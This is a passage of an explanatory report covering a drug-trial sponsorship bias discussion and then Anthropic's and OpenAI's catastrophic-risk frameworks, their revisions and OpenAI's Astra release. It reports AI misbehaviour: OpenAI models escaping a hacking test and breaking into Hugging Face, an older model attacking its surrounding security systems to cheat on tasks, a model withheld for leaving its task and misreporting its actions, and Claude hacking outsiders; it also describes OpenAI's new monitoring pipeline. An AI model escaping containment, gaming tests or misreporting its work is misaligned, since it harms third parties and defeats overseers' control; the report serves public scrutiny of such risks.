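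The main outcome was how long patients stayed on their assigned drug, for up to 18 months. Patients stop taking a drug because it doesn't work or because they can't tolerate it, so this measure captured both benefits and harms.

| Drug | Average daily dose | Stopped within 18 months | Median time before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 20.1 mg | 64% | 9.2 months |
| Perphenazine | 20.8 mg | 75% | 5.6 months |
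| Risperidone | 3.9 mg | 74% | 4.8 months |
| Quetiapine | 543 mg | 82% | 4.6 months |
| Ziprasidone | 113 mg | 79% | 3.5 months |

Olanzapine did best, but 30% of the patients taking it gained at least 7% of their body weight, compared with 7% to 16% on the other drugs. Its lead over perphenazine was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Perphenazine did about as well as the other three newer drugs. More patients stopped taking it because of movement problems, although the rated severity of those problems did not differ significantly between the drugs.

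Critics objected that the doses favoured olanzapine. Doctors could prescribe up to 30 mg of it, 50% above the approved maximum. MDedge's *CATIE’s surprises* calculated that doses of risperidone, quetiapine and ziprasidone equivalent to the olanzapine dose would have been about 50% higher than those patients took. Lieberman and colleagues replied that their doses were generally similar to those in ordinary US practice. That was true of risperidone and ziprasidone, but patients took about 40% more olanzapine and quetiapine than usual. Quetiapine still did poorly despite the higher doses.

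Another objection was that some groups had more patients who had to switch drugs. About half of the olanzapine group had no other antipsychotic to give up, because they were taking none or were already on olanzapine. In the ziprasidone group, 30% had no other antipsychotic to give up. *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy* argues that switching is risky for fairly stable patients and that this biased the results. Lieberman and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for patients' earlier drugs, which answers at least part of the objection.

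Perphenazine's good results also have limits. The researchers did not give it to patients with tardive dyskinesia, a lasting movement disorder that antipsychotics can cause. They kept the comparisons fair by leaving those patients out of every comparison with perphenazine, but the results may not apply to people with the disorder. The disorder can also take years to develop, so the 18-month trial may have missed some cases.

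CATIE removed the sponsor's financial interest, but its researchers still had to choose the doses. Heres and colleagues suggest that companies running comparative trials ask the rival drug's maker to propose its dose. CATIE's researchers had taken similar advice, but critics still disputed the doses.

### What quality checks miss

The pattern extends across medicine. Cochrane found a 27% gap between sponsored and other studies, which is smaller than the gap Heres and colleagues' figures suggest, perhaps because their sample included only trials that compared rival products. Oostrom also found a larger sponsorship effect when she compared only industry-funded trials.

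The sponsored studies in Cochrane's review did at least as well as the others on the usual quality checks. These cover how researchers assigned patients to groups, whether staff could predict the next assignment, how many patients dropped out and whether the report included the planned outcomes. Heres and colleagues also praised the quality of many company trials. In their sample, the nine trials without company funding had only 9 to 113 patients per group, and those at the lower end would miss most real differences.

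A trial that compares a new drug with 20 mg of haloperidol could pass all of these checks, so much of the bias probably arises before a trial begins, when companies choose the comparator, dose and patients, or after it ends, when they decide what to publish and emphasise. An excessive dose would matter most for side effects, but the evidence on those is much weaker. Cochrane found only four papers that compared how sponsored and other studies reported harms, and their combined result was too uncertain to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

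## Anthropic's danger thresholds and the dropped promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first AI company to publish a safety framework when it released the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

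The policy covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as large-scale devastation that a model causes directly, either because someone misuses it or because it acts against its designers' intentions.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic based its scheme on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, set the safeguards a model needed once it reached a certain ability. A model that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, for example, needed ASL-3 safeguards. These included filters against dangerous requests. They also included stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

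Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

As an exception, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

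### Changes before the first hard test

Anthropic loosened other rules in October 2024. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards, only more testing. The company also doubled the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. It disclosed at the time that its latest tests had run three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. But the same revision also added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

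In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It could now reach ASL-3 without first deciding how to recognise a model that needed ASL-4. Its reason was that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat groups.

Anthropic next changed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for or under pressure from a government. The change excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards.

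The company explained the change in the policy's changelog, arguing that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters, than through theft, and that few employees were capable of theft. This is a reasonable argument that theft is unlikely, but a single thief could pass the weights on to many other people.

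The timing alone would be weak evidence of a commercial motive, but *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) makes it somewhat stronger. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, recalls that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to protect the weights even from technical employees with authorised access, which he considers an unrealistic goal in the time the company had. If they were right about the old standard, then without the change Anthropic would have had to delay the launch or break its own policy. The change removed no safeguard that an earlier model had needed, because no earlier model had required ASL-3.

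### Tests that could not rule out danger

Anthropic also had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. By 2025 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either, because passing these tests does not prove that a model can help an amateur make a weapon. It gave Opus 4 the stricter safeguards anyway. It then supported a large laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models are usually available by the time such a trial ends.

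The threshold for AI research raised the same difficulty. One of its two levels was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but acknowledged that ruling out the ability was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One of those assessments was a survey of the company's own staff.

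Staff who use a model every day may be the best judges of whether it could replace a junior colleague. But they have a stake in the company, and their answers helped decide whether the company faced extra duties. Surveying outside researchers would have reduced this bias, though they would have known less about the job.

Anthropic could not be sure whether the model had crossed either threshold. It acted as if the model had crossed the biology threshold, but declared that the model had not crossed the one for AI research. It did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, which was similar in content to the safety case that the AI research threshold would have required.

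### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks later, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such sentence. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

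Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. It still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. But it weakened its commitments about future models, including by dropping the promise to pause. Security strong enough to stop government-backed thieves and a detailed safety case for models that can do AI research are now only recommendations for the industry.

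Anthropic also changed the categories of risk, adding sabotage by AI systems and removing radiological and nuclear weapons. It stopped mentioning cyberattacks, although these had never been a full category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals.

The table compares the old and new thresholds for AI research. "Effective scaling" is roughly the growth in AI ability from more computing power and better methods.

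| Version | Wording of the threshold | What would cross it | What Anthropic would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower level | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | A model that can do one junior job, even if AI progress barely speeds up | Explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals |
| 2.2, upper level | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | A model that greatly speeds up AI progress, whether or not it can replace anyone | Protect the weights against state-backed thieves, as most people understood it, or pause |
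| 3.0 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | A model that doubles the pace of progress | Pursue its own published safety goals |

Suppose a model could do everything a junior researcher does, but a shortage of computing power meant that AI progress sped up by only 30%. The field would then make about 16 months' worth of progress in a year. The model would cross the old lower threshold but not the new one, which requires 24 months' worth. The new wording is close to how Anthropic had already interpreted its upper threshold, so the change in effect removed the lower threshold, which Anthropic had just struggled to rule out.

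The rewrite was not a sudden response to Opus 4.6, though it looks suspicious. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that staff had been discussing something like it since January 2025. The new sabotage category also covers some of the same danger. It applies to models that have wide access to sensitive systems and could plausibly do lasting harm, even if they cannot replace a researcher.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the threshold means doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. A model that made every researcher at the company twice as productive might therefore still fall below the threshold. It also made clear that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee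 the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In May, it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the separate recommendations for the industry.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests, which could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous results made a weak case for asking anyone else to stop.

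The company also called the political climate "anti-regulatory" and said governments were more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. It argued that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

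The underlying argument is that if Anthropic stopped while its rivals continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

This argument could be right, but any of the leading companies could use it. If each expects the others to continue, none of them stops, even if all of them would prefer a general pause. Karnofsky doubts that they all would, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a joint pause was never likely and the old promise would have achieved little, but if some rivals were willing to stop together, dropping the promise made an agreement harder to reach.

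Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay in a competitor clause, which makes its duties depend on what its rivals do. If it has a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other, so the clause may rarely apply.

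Williams and Freund accept that rivals are a real problem, but argue that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation that would bind everyone. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that the company had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that it would override too much state law and make it too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the text to protect the states' role, and that the power to halt a model needed a check against abuse.

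### A reason not to declare a threshold crossed

Under the old policy, Anthropic decided whether its own models had crossed a threshold and also faced the consequences. Karnofsky writes that declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to judge that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

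Senior employees don't usually describe such pressure in public, and the account is credible because the policy itself makes the incentive easy to see. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and the pressure was one of his main arguments for it. His view that the calls were reasonable is harder to rely on, since people rarely notice their own bias. No published document shows that the pressure changed a decision.

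Judging by the biology case, the pressure was probably strongest at the higher thresholds, which could have forced Anthropic to stop work for years. In the biology case, it applied ASL-3 safeguards before it had proof that they were necessary, and later described their cost to the company as reasonable. It is much easier for a company to be cautious about a threshold that requires better filters than about one that could let its rivals overtake it.

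Version 3.0 reduces the incentive by letting Anthropic admit that a model is dangerous without having to pause. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months. If it concludes in a report that the danger is high, it must explain any decision to go ahead. If that explanation depends largely on the risks that rivals already pose, its board and the Trust must approve the report.

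Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exception for rivals, they argue, it would have had a reason to play down how much danger its own models added. But they acknowledge that a pause would have been a sacrifice that showed Anthropic took the danger seriously, while a report admitting high risk alongside a new release would attract much less attention.

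Another remedy would have been to let someone else decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the best system would probably have third parties judge companies' safety arguments. But it gave no outside body the power to stop a release, and it noted that no well-established organisations existed even to review its reports. Until such a body exists, the company chooses between thresholds it may be reluctant to declare crossed and thresholds that require little of it.

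### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Defenders of the rewrite point out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Critics reply that its employees had described a firmer commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects examples. When a critic complained that it was unclear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast.

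Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for this impression. Thomas, who thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, wrote that he and others showed poor judgement in using stronger language in 2023 and 2024.

The impression was valuable to the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to advocate voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation, saying the aim had been to test rules that governments could later write into law. California's Senate Bill 53 did write some such rules into law.

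A company that promises to pause has to do little until a model comes close to the threshold, but the promise can attract staff and goodwill from the start. Anthropic therefore benefited for several years from a promise that it withdrew before having to keep it. That does not show that anyone made the promise in bad faith. Karnofsky says he had expected companies to object to requirements they could not meet, and some safeguards that looked impossible might have proved achievable.

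Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change early. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have chosen a quieter option, such as defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them.

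Chris Painter of METR was more worried about what would replace the thresholds. He told *TIME* that without a fixed point that halts development, danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm. But he welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the rewrite in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list. Four of the complaints concerned the company's growth, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Others concerned the leaked bill and a letter to Congress that blamed a faulty setup, not the model's goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

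Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic uses this framework to meet its duties under California's law, so it can change much of its better-known policy without changing its legal obligations.

Amodei replied at length. He called the complaints about growth ordinary business and accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the bill and one public remark better. He defended both the rewrite and the second framework as necessary for flexibility. He then listed safety choices from the past year that he said had cost the company commercially and "far outweigh" Calvin's examples. They included:

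- supporting California's safety law when AI regulation was politically unpopular
- filtering biological requests aggressively
- delaying the release of its model Mythos
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- a dispute with the US Department of War

Mowshowitz agrees that these choices had substantial downsides and does not suspect a scheme behind them. He adds that in several cases other considerations, not all of them public, had forced the company to make them.

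The list is good evidence against the view that Anthropic does whatever earns the most. It is weaker evidence about the thresholds, because most of the items don't concern whether a model is too dangerous. The most relevant items are the biological filters, which sometimes block legitimate customers and which Anthropic has kept without proof that its models pose a high risk. But Anthropic can keep training and selling models with the filters in place, which it could not do during a pause.

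### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No security incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

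Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier. New shareholders generally want growth, and no rule in the policy appears to have forced the delay. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over a rival. Commercial motives alone don't easily explain why a company would do this voluntarily.

The timing of the announcement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had already raised its money. Better security also protects its most valuable asset from competitors. Calls for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington, where Amodei was proposing a law to slow down the whole industry. A voluntary delay makes that proposal more persuasive, and the law would stop rivals from using Anthropic's caution to catch up. Anthropic may therefore lose less by delaying than it seems, but this does not show that its safety reasons were false. Outsiders also cannot check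 when training would otherwise have begun.

Some sceptics had expected Anthropic to slow down eventually. The day before the announcement, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argued that the company was racing to build the most capable AI it thought it could control, and would then pause and use its lead to do safety research. On this view, a delay is part of the company's plan for the race. CA23 also predicted that this lead would be less than a month. If the lead is already that short, a six-week delay could lose all of it, which would make the delay harder to dismiss as a gesture.

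Earlier that month, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res (2026), had made a different complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He argued that anyone who builds such a dangerous technology because others will build it anyway has an even greater duty to change that situation. A six-week delay does not meet that standard, though Amodei's call for legislation partly does.

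In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive claims that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission (Amodei, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was not convinced that this was a consistent pattern. In April he had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice to itself, but he did not specify how long the pause or how large the sacrifice would have to be. He also wrote then that he had more hope in stands a company takes at the time than in promises about what it will do later.

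The delay is one such stand. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he presented the delay as a precaution, not as the result of a model crossing a threshold. But he did announce one standing rule, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to research how to make later models more capable. The rule is experimental, and Amodei describes it as a small first step towards a speed limit.

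## OpenAI's danger thresholds and the clause about competitors

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own. OpenAI also formed a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group to oversee the work, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies. The company rewrote the framework in April 2025. It was about to rewrite it again in August 2026, when one of its models approached the highest danger level for the first time.

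### Three categories and two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three categories of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two capability thresholds in each.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a person with basic training real help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
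| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

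OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity. A model at the High level in any category also needs strong security during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model. It must "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

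The framework gives several pages of example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it built one.

The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it.

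### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI changed the categories, the levels and the rules for release in 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
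| Condition for release | Risk no higher than medium after safeguards | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under conditions |

In the 2023 version, a model counted as a critical persuasion risk if it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI still listed persuasion as a risk category in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (February 7, 2025), but removed the category less than ten weeks later.

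OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision focused more sharply on the risks that matter most. OpenAI would now track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers needed a society-wide response. The company would instead address persuasion through its rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its guidelines for model behaviour, and investigations of covert influence campaigns.

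Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but argues that OpenAI is still responsible for its own share. In practice, a ban on political campaigning restrains customers, while a tracked category requires OpenAI to measure how persuasive each new model is and to hold back any model that exceeds the threshold.

OpenAI had a reasonable case on measurement, because researchers can check whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a virus but cannot easily test whether it could swing an election. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is also suited to sudden catastrophes, whereas manipulation could do great damage through many small effects, and harm to distressed users happens one person at a time.

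The company also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Persuasiveness is useful in products that sell, advise or motivate, so limiting it could cost OpenAI far more business than limiting help with nerve gas. But no published document shows that this affected the decision, and the old threshold was not close to blocking a release, since OpenAI had rated GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, as only just medium risk for persuasion.

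The same revision made other parts of the framework stricter or clearer. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by a critic who tracks companies' safety commitments, called the new version clearly better than the old one, particularly because it covered the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it also called the framework "totally inadequate" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

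OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers harmful manipulation, a danger the company had decided not to track in its earlier framework. OpenAI wrote the new document to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice, and the code requires developers to assess that risk. But the full document applies mainly to models that OpenAI has already released to the public, so it does not replace a threshold that could stop a model's development.

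### The clause about rivals

In the 2025 framework OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another company developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that category only if it:

- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk
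- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI reasoned that a rival's reckless release would make the world more dangerous and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that danger. If a rival offers a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a terrorist blocked by OpenAI's filters can use that model instead. The filters would then prevent little harm but would still block some legitimate biologists, who might also move to the rival.

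The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than a rival's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would work between two companies with the same clause, since neither could drop below the other. But if a third company with no such rule released a dangerous model with almost no protection, both could in principle lower their safeguards until they were only slightly better than the third company's.

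The first condition should prevent such a large drop, because a second poorly protected model would probably add to the danger. It might be cheaper, easier to use or better at the harmful task. But OpenAI makes this judgment itself, while it is losing customers to a less restricted product.

The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not separately require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but readers may find it hard to tell how much a rival's conduct affected the decision.

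OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra, the first model to put its Critical threshold to the test.

### Astra approaches the Critical threshold

In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, reached the open internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 25 Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some outside experts thought those models might have crossed the Critical threshold. One version of that threshold is the ability to carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal, which sounds much like what happened. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High.

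Astra, a newer model, was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's tests in early August showed a large improvement in Astra's coding and hacking ability. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through software tools.

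OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on August 18. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still delaying its largest planned training run, although smaller runs continued.

The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so the threshold was not the only reason for the slowdown and may not have been the main one. A break-in at another company is harder to ignore or reinterpret than a test score.

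OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

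OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This is a substantial increase for a company short of chips, though it doesn't apply to the rest of OpenAI's work.

### Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra, but it stopped only the parts that did not meet its new controls.

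OpenAI could defend this from the framework's text. In August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and the framework requires extra safeguards for a model expected to reach that level but does not clearly require a halt. OpenAI was adding such safeguards. It restarted its large training run on August 28, saying the new requirements were in place. Four days later it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and, in the same announcement, declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

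The promise to halt therefore never applied to a model that OpenAI had officially called Critical. By the time the company applied that label, it had already decided that the conditions for continuing were met.

This sequence is not necessarily improper. OpenAI began protecting against the danger before it was sure the danger was real, which is better than waiting for a formal finding. But the company itself decided when the evidence was strong enough, wrote the standard for adequate safeguards and judged that it had met that standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but did not.

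On August 18, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to unify its new safeguards across training and release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as rewriting the whole rulebook. OpenAI released Astra two weeks later under the old framework.

The evidence that OpenAI had a commercial motive is weaker than the timing suggests, although changing the rules while testing a model against them looks suspicious. OpenAI used the 2025 wording and found that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, rather than raising the threshold to let the model pass beneath it. The changes it described in August also made training slower and more expensive.

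### The grounds for release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, gave the evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In other tests, with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

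OpenAI gave two arguments for releasing the model anyway. The first was that criminals would struggle to misuse it. In tests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also added filters, monitoring of riskier accounts and a team to respond to new tricks, but it gave no figure for how many requests got past the model and these other safeguards combined.

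The other argument was that Astra was less likely to cause harm on its own initiative. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for the older model in what appears to be the same evaluation, and also gives zero for Astra.

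A perfect score on a new test is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around one known failure, and a model might behave differently in a situation nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes assessments of the model's alignment by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so some of the evidence came from outside the company, but OpenAI alone decided to release the model.

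On September 3 OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI repeated that this was its first Critical model. It had first announced that it could not rule out that level 27 days earlier.

Caution had drawbacks for OpenAI's business. The company at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people working on defence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported a warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Customers who pay for an assistant that works for hours will be unhappy if it stops halfway.

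But the Critical label was also useful in marketing because it marked Astra as exceptionally capable, and the launch post advertised the model's perfect ExploitBench score. A company gives up much less by calling a model dangerous if it can release the model two days later.

### After Astra

OpenAI soon showed that it would also hold a model back. In late September it withdrew a planned release (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). The model was apparently GPT-6.1. The concern was whether the model stayed within its assigned task and accurately told users what it had done, not whether it had reached a new capability threshold.

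Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that there was any debate, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

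The day before the withdrawal became news, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies write a structured argument about risk before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It compared these arguments to the safety cases that aviation and nuclear companies prepare, but acknowledged that AI companies could not yet make theirs as rigorous. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize the practice.

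OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the day before, still assesses models in each tracked category against the High and Critical thresholds.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

While OpenAI was preparing Astra, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, which is based on that report, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

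"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

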